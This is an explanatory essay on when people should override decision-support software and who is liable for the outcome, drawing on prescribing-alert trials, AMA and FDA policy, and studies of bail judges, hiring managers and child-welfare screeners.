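# Human Overrides of AI Decision Support and Who Answers for Them

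## What an override is and when it improves a decision

Decision support is software that gives a person an alert, score, classification or recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Doctors see it when they prescribe, judges when they decide on bail, caseworkers when they assess a claim, and commanders and intelligence analysts when they choose targets. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or ignore the software's output, and most of these people are allowed to make one. Institutions that use the software have to settle when people may override it, what they must write down, and who is liable if the decision does harm.

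### One alert in Philadelphia

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Taking them together can cause bleeding, probably because the antibiotic disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K and inhibits a liver enzyme that helps break down warfarin. *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a review of such interactions, cites a study in which long-term warfarin patients who took this antibiotic had about five times the rate of hospital admissions for bleeding (confidence interval 2 to nearly 13).

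*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a pop-up that two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania began testing in August 2006. It blocked any order combining the two drugs, and its text prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa". A doctor who still wanted both drugs could phone the pharmacist or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second option for seven alerts over the whole study.

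Each of those seven was an override, and the explanation the doctor entered was an override reason. An override is *appropriate* if reviewers applying stated criteria judge that it was correct given what the doctor knew at the time. It could therefore be appropriate even if the patient later bled. The software here was a simple rule about a pair of drugs, not a modern AI model, but the same terms apply to both.

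The trial randomised 1,971 clinicians. Half got the pop-up, and the other half, the control group, got the usual phone call from a pharmacist about the risk. The investigators counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not re-order the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the alerts in the pop-up group and 13.5% of the equivalent moments in the control group. The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the pop-up, but it stopped the trial early because four patients in the pop-up group had waited for a drug they needed or gone without it. Their records showed no resulting injury.

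That 57% measures obedience to the alert, which is different from good prescribing. A doctor who correctly insisted on both drugs was counted as a failure, while one who wrongly gave up the combination was counted as a success. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it's unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

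### Kinds of output, and what happens if nobody acts

An alert flags a possible problem, like the pop-up above. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something is, such as a defendant missing a court date. A classification sorts a case into a category ("malignant", "benign"), and a recommendation names an action. One system can produce several of these. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) outlines a military example in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian damage, choose one, and ask the system for ways to strike it.

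Overriding a recommendation is easy to define, but overriding a score is less clear. A judge who releases a defendant with a score of 7 out of 10 has overridden something only if a policy links a 7 to detention; otherwise the judge has weighed the score along with everything else. With a ranked list, an analyst can cross off a target but may never learn about the candidates that the system left out or ranked low. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the decision before the human enters it, which means the human never gets the chance to override some of the software's influence.

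Designers also choose how hard an override is. A soft stop is an alert the user can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the action unless someone else approves it or the user changes the order. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) use nearly the same definition in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more loosely, for any alert that demands a response before the prescriber can continue, which would include many alerts that a single click dismisses. Penn Medicine called the Philadelphia pop-up a "nearly hard stop", which the clinician can override by certifying the need through a deliberately inconvenient method.

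A similar choice exists for systems that can carry out an action themselves. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. An inattentive person in the loop therefore delays every action, whereas one on the loop in effect accepts every output and can override only by noticing the problem in time.

Counting overrides takes care because people often click one thing and do another. A doctor may dismiss a warning about a warfarin order and lower the dose an hour later. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed studies of prescribing alerts and found three that had measured acceptance both from button clicks and from the patient's chart. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart. Physicians may also appear to accept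 an alert and then override it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted some apparent acceptances as overrides because physicians had backed out of an order and then placed the identical one within 48 hours.

### Four outcomes and two errors

An output can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or override it. Accepting a right output and overriding a wrong one are both fine. The other two combinations are errors, which researchers usually call under-reliance (rejecting advice that was right) and over-reliance (accepting advice that was wrong).

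Automation bias, a well-known cause of error, is the tendency to accept an automated output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Omission errors are easy to forget because there is nothing on the screen to override, but a missing alert is also an output and can be wrong.

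Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after seeing many that do not matter, and it pushes people towards under-reliance. Hussain and colleagues trace the idea to research on false alarms in aviation and nuclear plants, where people once called it the "cry-wolf effect". Before a 1997 plane crash they mention, control tower operators had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it went off falsely so often. There may have been some fatigue in Philadelphia too, where the pop-up worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective. The same doctor can easily both under-rely and over-rely on alerts, dismissing pop-ups all day while assuming that an order without one must be safe.

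### When overrides raise accuracy

Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. People wrongly override right outputs with probability *q*, and they catch and correct wrong outputs with probability *c*. The final decision is correct if the output was right and the person left it alone, or if the output was wrong and the person fixed it:

accuracy = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If people accepted everything, accuracy would simply be *a*. Subtract that, and overrides help only if

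(1 − *a*)*c* > *aq*

The left side is the errors people fix and the right side is the errors they introduce. Now take a system that is right 90% of the time, and people who catch half of its mistakes (*a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.50). If they wrongly override 5% of the right outputs, 1,000 cases come out like this:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output right (900) | 855 correct decisions | 45 new errors |
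| Output wrong (100) | 50 errors let through | 50 errors fixed |

That is 905 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.905, which is half a percentage point better than the software alone. If *q* rises to 10%, people introduce 90 errors and fix 50, so accuracy drops to 0.86 and they would have done better to accept every output. The break-even *q* is about 5.6%.

The margin shrinks fast as the software improves. At *a* = 0.99, only 10 outputs per 1,000 are wrong, and people who catch half of them fix five. To improve on the software alone, they must introduce fewer than five errors across the 990 right outputs, so *q* has to stay below about 0.5%, which very few people can manage.

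For the same reason, an override rate alone can't show whether people are overriding well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who override it one time in three. Accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong outputs, and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

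In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one, and *c* counts only the cases where that happens. Published measures of reliance don't always match *q* and *c*. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, measures reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Someone who initially agrees with 80% of the right outputs and refuses to switch on half of the rest would score 50% for under-reliance on that measure, but their *q* would be 10%.

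### Real values, and why they move

Lyell and colleagues provide approximate real-world values for *q* and *c*. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine simulated patients each, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. The students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios (*q*). When a false alert warned them off a safe drug, they obeyed it 64.3% of the time, so they overrode it 35.7% of the time (*c*). With these values, the break-even accuracy is about 81%. Students like these should obey every alert if more than 81% of the alerts are right, but their overrides help if fewer are.

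Real prescribing alerts often fall below that line. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier review that found low positive predictive value, meaning that many alerts weren't clinically relevant. That would favour letting people override, although the 81% is a rough figure. It comes from students in a simulation whose instructions described the alerts as highly accurate, and it leaves out the errors that no alert flagged.

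Those unflagged errors are the more worrying part of the experiment. With no software, the students missed 49.1% of the genuine prescribing errors. When the software was running but failed to flag the error, they missed 77.8%. In both conditions they had a drug reference and an instruction to double-check. The software itself can therefore lower a person's *c*, so *c* can't be measured once and treated as fixed.

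*c* may fall furthest in the most reliable systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. If *c* dropped to 0.20 at *a* = 0.99, the permissible *q* would drop to about 0.2%. Design changes can also move *c* and *q* together. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who got explanations written by a language model agreed often with correct predictions but recovered least from incorrect ones. The differences were not statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows why researchers need to report *c* and *q* separately.

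Overrides are easier to justify when they are selective, because the *a* in the formula is an average. A system that is right 99% of the time overall might be wrong most of the time for some recognisable group of patients, and a doctor who overrides only for that group faces a much easier test than the overall figure implies. The *Pneumocystis* exemption in Philadelphia worked on this principle. The designers knew the rule was likely to be wrong for a certain type of case, so they exempted those cases.

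### Errors with different costs

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Wrongly overriding the warfarin alert risks a haemorrhage, while wrongly obeying it risks leaving an infection untreated. Suppose following a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one. Overrides then reduce total harm if *k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *aq*. In the example above with *q* at 10%, where people introduced 90 errors while fixing 50, overriding reduces harm once *k* exceeds 1.8. A *k* below 1 makes the condition harder to meet.

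Somebody has to choose *k*, because it can't be determined from an accuracy study. The Philadelphia ethics board faced a version of this choice when it weighed a large drop in risky orders against four delayed or missed treatments, and it decided that the four were enough reason to stop. Delay also does harm, even when the final decision is correct, and in some settings that harm matters most.

### May, must explain, must pay

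People arguing about overrides often confuse three questions: who may override, who must explain the override, and who is liable if it goes wrong. In Philadelphia, a doctor could override alone for one specific reason and otherwise had to involve the pharmacist. That rule settled the first question and part of the second, but not who would have been liable if a patient had bled to death.

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports data from ten US clinical sites, where prescribers overrode 91% of interaction alerts. Only two sites required a reason. Sites ask for reasons for different purposes: to warn the pharmacist, to make the doctor think twice, to find out which alerts are useless, and to have evidence on file in case of a malpractice claim. A doctor who quickly clicks "will monitor" might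 create that evidence without helping the patient.

Some prescribers entered "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician" in the reason box for orders they had placed themselves and were often ultimately responsible for. The software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist, who might never learn of the supposed deferral. Wright and colleagues call this category "potentially troublesome", with good reason.

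At least three parties may have to pay for harm. The doctor may be liable in negligence for falling below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional. The deployer, the organisation that put the system to use, may be liable for how it set the system up or staffed it. The maker may face product liability, which covers harm from a defective product and often requires no proof of negligence. Answering one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. A hospital could let its doctors override the system freely, without giving reasons, and still leave them to pay any damages. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable individual for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That would settle who answers for a strike, but the officer would still need enough time and information to reject a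 target.

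## The view that the professional should decide and answer for the result

On this view, the professional handling the case should make the decision and answer for it. Software may advise, but the professional may ignore its advice. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wrote versions of this view into policy twice in 2026. When the AMA announced the first set of policies, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". Armed forces hold commanders responsible on a similar principle.

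### What the person in the room knows

A doctor can know things about a patient that nobody has entered into the software. *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a Bizcommunity opinion piece written from a malpractice insurance perspective, argues that an algorithm can't sense hesitation in a patient's voice or feel that an abdomen is rigid. The abdomen is the better example, since a microphone can at least pick up the hesitation.

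WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes a decision by Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor in Boston. His patient, who was on a ventilator, tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia, and his team wanted to switch to an antibiotic that targets that bacterium. But Abdulnour remembered seeing the patient a few months earlier with the same symptoms and test result, and treatment for strep hadn't worked. He suspected the test was picking up the old infection. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, whether this was plausible, read its references, and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator, and later testing supported the decision.

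Abdulnour's case shows how a person can sensibly reject a reliable output, although it wasn't an override of decision support, because he rejected a lab result and the AI agreed with him. The test gives false positives in only 3% to 4% of patients, but that figure is an average, and he had good reason to think this patient was an exception. This is a single success story told by the doctor involved, and a doctor whose memory had misled them would be less likely to describe the case on the radio.

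The case is also awkward support for giving the doctor the final say, because the decisive fact, an earlier illness, was presumably in the hospital's records, where software with access to them could have found it. The argument from local knowledge is strongest for things that nobody writes down, and it gets weaker as software gains access to more of the chart, sometimes including old notes the doctor hasn't read.

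### The patient's goals and the doctor's licence

Even with better information, somebody has to make a value judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than another (the *k* in the earlier formula). Two patients with identical test results may reasonably disagree about whether to accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a framework in which the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society hold physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that fit the patient's goals.

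A more accurate model doesn't refute this argument, because accuracy data can't establish which risks a patient should prefer. But the argument only supports leaving the choice of treatment to the doctor and patient, which is less than its proponents need to show. Whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour is a factual question that software might answer better, and the argument gives the doctor no special authority over it.

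Doctors can also be held accountable. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, a court can make the doctor testify, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Software has no licence to lose, and *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, an AMA article on the association's November policies, makes clear that the AMA wants software to remain unlicensed. However, a patient can still sue the company that made the software, and the person who is easiest to discipline may not be the one who could have prevented the harm.

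Fairness also supports this view. Doctors who must answer for an outcome need the power to change it, because it would be unjust to punish them for following a recommendation they had no right to refuse. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. However, even if people without discretion shouldn't be blamed, it doesn't follow that people with discretion should take all the blame.

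This view also assumes that doctors keep their skills. If they get worse at spotting wrong outputs, there is less reason to give them the final decision. The AMA (2026) found in its annual survey that 81% of physicians now use AI in their practices and that 88% worry about losing skills.

### What the AMA adopted in 2026

In June, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, told the association to lobby for rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including systems that diagnose or prescribe. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* gives the fullest account. The rules would require these tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to come with auditable data on safety and efficacy. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* says the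 push came partly from the Texas delegation, which brought the idea to the national body.

For decision support, the delegates asked for tools to give doctors enough information to judge the advice, such as a grade for the evidence behind it. They were stricter with health insurers, whose software can recommend denying payment for a treatment. The AMA opposes letting AI replace a physician's review of those decisions. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool behind a denial, and to have the tools audited at least once a year. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading insurers to deny more requests.

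The June policies barely addressed who pays when care goes wrong, but on 29 October the AMA published a liability framework. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle which party covers the other's losses.

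When the delegates met again, they adopted a two-part policy on 9 November, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will seek laws under which doctors can't be held liable for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. It also holds that when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the doctor.

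The reported protection for refusing advice deserves some caution, because the NewsBreak item is a single paragraph paraphrasing the AMA. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) covers the same week's policy at greater length and describes a different protection, for physicians who use a tool as intended when it still injures a patient. It reports that the AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to answer for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a specific product, and wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. The two reports are compatible, but the exact wording of the protection for refusing advice matters a great deal, and a paraphrase can't establish it. All of this is a lobbying position that no legislature is obliged to adopt.

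The AMA's position dates back to at least November 2023, when its board approved AI principles. Imaging Technology News reported that they included a commitment to keep physicians' liability for using AI limited and in line with existing malpractice law.

### The medical boards' stricter version

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. In recommendations adopted in April 2024, it held that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and accountable for any harm that follows. Under the recommendations, a doctor who takes the software's advice should be able to give a reason for doing so, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should document why and be ready to defend the choice.

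In its strictest form, this view holds that the same professional decides, explains the decision and answers for the result, whether they followed the software or overrode it. This is harsh on a doctor whose hospital has made the tool compulsory. Bettelheim relays an AMA example in which software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot check the inputs. Under the 2024 recommendations, that doctor still answers for the result.

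The Federation's recommendations don't bind the boards. They may also change soon, since KFF reports that the Federation convened a workgroup in October 2026 to develop new recommendations on clinical AI.

### How US device law relies on the doctor

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. It doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, as the Digital Medicine Society, or DiMe, points out, so different rules govern the tool and the doctor who uses it. But the two are connected. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation on the assumption that a professional would be checking it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

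1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

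An AI that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however well it explains its output. An app that advises patients directly fails the third. The fourth condition makes the professional's judgment part of the legal test, because the maker can skip FDA review only if the doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

In September 2022 guidance interpreting these conditions, the FDA recommended that developers satisfy the fourth by describing the software's intended users and patients, the data it needs, how they tested it, and, in plain language, how its algorithm works. The FDA also wanted the software to show when a patient's data were missing or unexpected, which would help with the AMA's example of incomplete lab results.

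The FDA read the third condition narrowly. Software could offer a list of options, but it would be a device if it gave a single specific directive or a risk score for a particular disease, or if it was intended to support time-critical decisions. The FDA reasoned that people who need to act urgently rely more on automated advice and don't have time to consider other information. An alarm that warns of a possible stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, while an ordinary drug-interaction alert, similar to the Philadelphia pop-up, can be exempt.

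The time-critical test leaves the decision with the doctor, who may still ignore a sepsis alarm. But the FDA no longer counts on the doctor as the only safeguard, which is a significant concession. A professional's formal right to reject advice does little to make it safe if they have no time to examine it.

In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and loosened the rule on single recommendations, saying it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It kept time-critical software outside the exemption. The change makes some sense, because forcing developers to add bad options helps nobody. But someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has no alternative on the screen to prompt a second thought.

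Both versions of the guidance rely on doctors to check the advice when they can. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will, since the students in it could check and still missed most of the errors that the software didn't flag. The result doesn't carry over directly, because missing an unflagged error isn't the same as failing to question a recommendation on the screen. Still, the fourth condition tests only whether the doctor has the opportunity to review the advice, which clearly isn't enough.

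Leaving the final say to doctors can also protect an AI tool's maker in court. Bettelheim mentions an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

### Can doctors have both authority and protection?

The November policy, as NewsBreak reports it, seems contradictory. The vendor pays if a doctor follows bad advice from a defective tool, and the law protects a doctor who rejects good advice. In both cases the doctor has the final say but doesn't pay for a wrong decision.

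The second case is harder to defend. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, people wrongly overrode 45 correct outputs. The vendor isn't to blame for those 45, because its software was right. If the doctor is immune, a patient harmed by one of those overrides may have nobody to claim against.

Broad immunity also fits badly with the AMA's own reasoning. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises guidance that the AMA released on 13 October for AI that performs clinical functions. The guidance assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who rejects a correct warning had the authority and the control, had just been told about the risk, and could have prevented the harm, so all four criteria make the doctor accountable. When a hospital imposes a tool whose inputs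 the doctor can't see, the same criteria place accountability elsewhere, so the AMA has a much stronger case for asking institutions to answer for tools they make compulsory.

The best reply is that doctors shouldn't be immune from liability, but disagreeing with the software shouldn't count as negligence in itself. A court would ask whether a competent doctor could reasonably have made the same decision on what was known at the time, which is close to the definition of an appropriate override. A careless doctor would still be liable, whether or not they used AI, but a careful doctor would not be liable just because the software turned out to be right.

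A practical reason to want at least this much is that if the law shielded doctors who followed a tool but exposed those who rejected it, their safest course would be to accept everything. In the same 1,000 cases, that would avoid the 45 bad overrides but let through the 50 errors that people had been catching. The net loss is only five correct decisions, but it would be worse wherever following bad advice does more damage than rejecting good advice. Accepting everything would also defeat the purpose of giving doctors the final say.

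On this narrow reading, the position is consistent, because doctors answer for the quality of their judgment and not for whether they agreed with a machine. But the software's warning is part of what the doctor knew at the time, so the better the software's record, the stronger the reason a doctor needs for dismissing it, which the profession may not like. In its October framework, the AMA wrote that clinical "authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It was writing about AI, but it's hard to see why the same standard shouldn't apply to doctors who overrule AI.

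## The view that overrides should be limited where the system is more accurate

Many people who overrule software could not show that they do it well. Psychologists have compared human judgment with simple formulas since at least the 1950s, and economists have more recently measured what happens when judges and managers reject a formula's advice. The formula usually does better. One response is to limit overrides, or at least to take the power to override away from people who use it badly.

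### Meehl and the broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, put the question in its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, where he asked whether human judgment or a formula is better at combining information to make a prediction. To predict which patients will relapse, for example, a clinician can study each file and form a judgment, or a clerk can enter a few facts from the file into a formula fitted to past patients. Only about 20 comparisons of the two methods existed at the time, but *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, confirms that he already thought they strongly favoured the formula.

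Later studies mostly supported Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favoured the clinician. So the two methods were roughly even in many of those studies, and people sometimes overstate the advantage of formulas.

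These studies mostly compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, but the question with overrides is whether someone who has seen the formula's answer can tell when to reject it. Meehl thought that people sometimes could, and his example is still the standard one. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would override the formula, because it has no input for broken legs and the injury will keep him from going.

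The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected more broadly that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that an individual may differ from the group. But someone who has to decide knowing nothing else about the case will be wrong four times in five if they predict that the delinquent won't reoffend. If they do know something else, they have to judge whether it justifies departing from the statistic, as a broken leg would.

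### Why people see too many broken legs

The earlier formula shows how good a reason has to be. Overrides raise accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *aq*, which rearranges to

*c*/*q* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the system is right 90% of the time in a yes/no task, overrides will lower accuracy unless whatever prompts them turns up at least nine times as often when the output is wrong as when it is right. At 99% accuracy, it has to turn up 99 times as often. A broken leg easily meets this condition, but a defendant's nervous manner almost certainly doesn't, even if nervous defendants are slightly more likely to miss their court dates.

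People who override at random reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *c* equals *q* and the ratio is 1. Random overrides help only if the system is worse than a coin flip. Suppose the system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. If someone overrides a random fifth of the cases because they know the system is wrong that often, the number of correct decisions falls to 680.

Experience often doesn't correct the habit, because people see only some of their mistakes. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never finds out that the person would have turned up for trial, and a manager never sees how well a rejected applicant would have worked. But the judge does find out, probably from the news, when a released defendant commits a violent crime.

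That asymmetry also gives judges a motive to override that has little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for judges. A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can presumably point to that advice if the release goes badly, but a judge who releases someone against the advice cannot.

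### Bail judges

In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. These decisions suit this kind of research because they depend heavily on predicting how the defendant would behave if released, and courts make a huge number of them. But nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved, so researchers can't tell whether an algorithm was right to recommend release.

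Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using cases from New York City, where judges differ in leniency and defendants are assigned to them largely by chance. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and had an algorithm "jail" the riskiest until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. Everyone the algorithm left free had been released by a real judge, so their outcomes were on record. The team also simulated a wider policy, in which the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These results are less certain because the simulation has to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

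Kleinberg's team compared judges with an algorithm that the judges had never seen. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation and could reject it for any reason. Their data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool was a simple points system based on facts such as age and prior arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

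A high override rate could just mean that a judge is more lenient than the tool's designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest.

This runs into the same missing outcomes. Their solution again relied on near-random assignment of judges:

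1. Take everyone at or below a given risk score, and look at how often each judge released people in that group and how often the released ones misbehaved.
2. Plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, and extend the line to an imaginary judge who releases the whole group.
3. Repeat this for other score cutoffs, so that every judge has an algorithm with a matching release rate to compete against.

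The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The method depends on the extended lines being accurate, but the result barely changed when the researchers drew them in other ways. Compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, 95% of judges did worse. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main findings.

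The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, but they used the rest of the file differently. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicts misconduct especially well. They were also more likely than the stronger judges to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, which does predict it. The stronger judges relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

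The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. When a defendant out on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' decisions hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white ones. Most of the drop was among people the algorithm rated as safe to release, a pattern that is hard to attribute to local knowledge.

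However, the judges in this city had very little of the extra information that the doctors in section two claim to have. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted under five minutes, and typically included no questions for the defendant. Their extra information was mostly a few more lines of text. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides by hurried people reading a file, and weaker evidence about a doctor who has examined the patient.

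### Managers and a hiring test

A similar pattern appears in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The data from after testing began cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

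The main outcome was how long workers stayed, which matters in this industry because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Managers had chosen to hire these yellow and red applicants, presumably because they saw promise in them. An earlier abstract of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that introducing the test across 131 locations lengthened workers' stays by about 15%.

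Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a better color rating on the test went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when the applicant pools were similar. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those hires should have been better.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial because nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down would look as if they had ignored the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem but couldn't eliminate it.

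They also became more cautious over time. In the 2015 abstract, they concluded that firms could improve hiring by limiting managers' discretion. In the 2017 abstract, they said only that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that test scores identify long-staying workers better than managers' discretion does. But the study compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. No firm in it banned exceptions, so it can't show that the ideal number is zero.

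### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence against limiting overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help its child-abuse hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

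The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the tool had shown some screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones shown. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They were dealing with real families and did not know about the fault, which makes the finding more convincing than most laboratory results.

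They could do it because, besides seeing the score, they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes their success to this access, since the correct child-welfare history was still in the system even when the tool had miscounted it.

But the study called a score wrong when it differed from the one the same model would have produced from correct data, regardless of what later happened to the child. Screeners who rejected a faulty score were therefore often moving towards the score the model would have given with correct data. This shows that people can catch bad inputs, but not that they can beat the model when its inputs are good, which the bail judges failed to do. The two findings are reasonably consistent, because a zero where there should be a history of abuse is a broken-leg case, while a defendant's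 out-of-state address is usually a fact that judges weigh too heavily. Many of the county's errors were also mild, so the screeners may have faced fewer dramatic mistakes than this account suggests.

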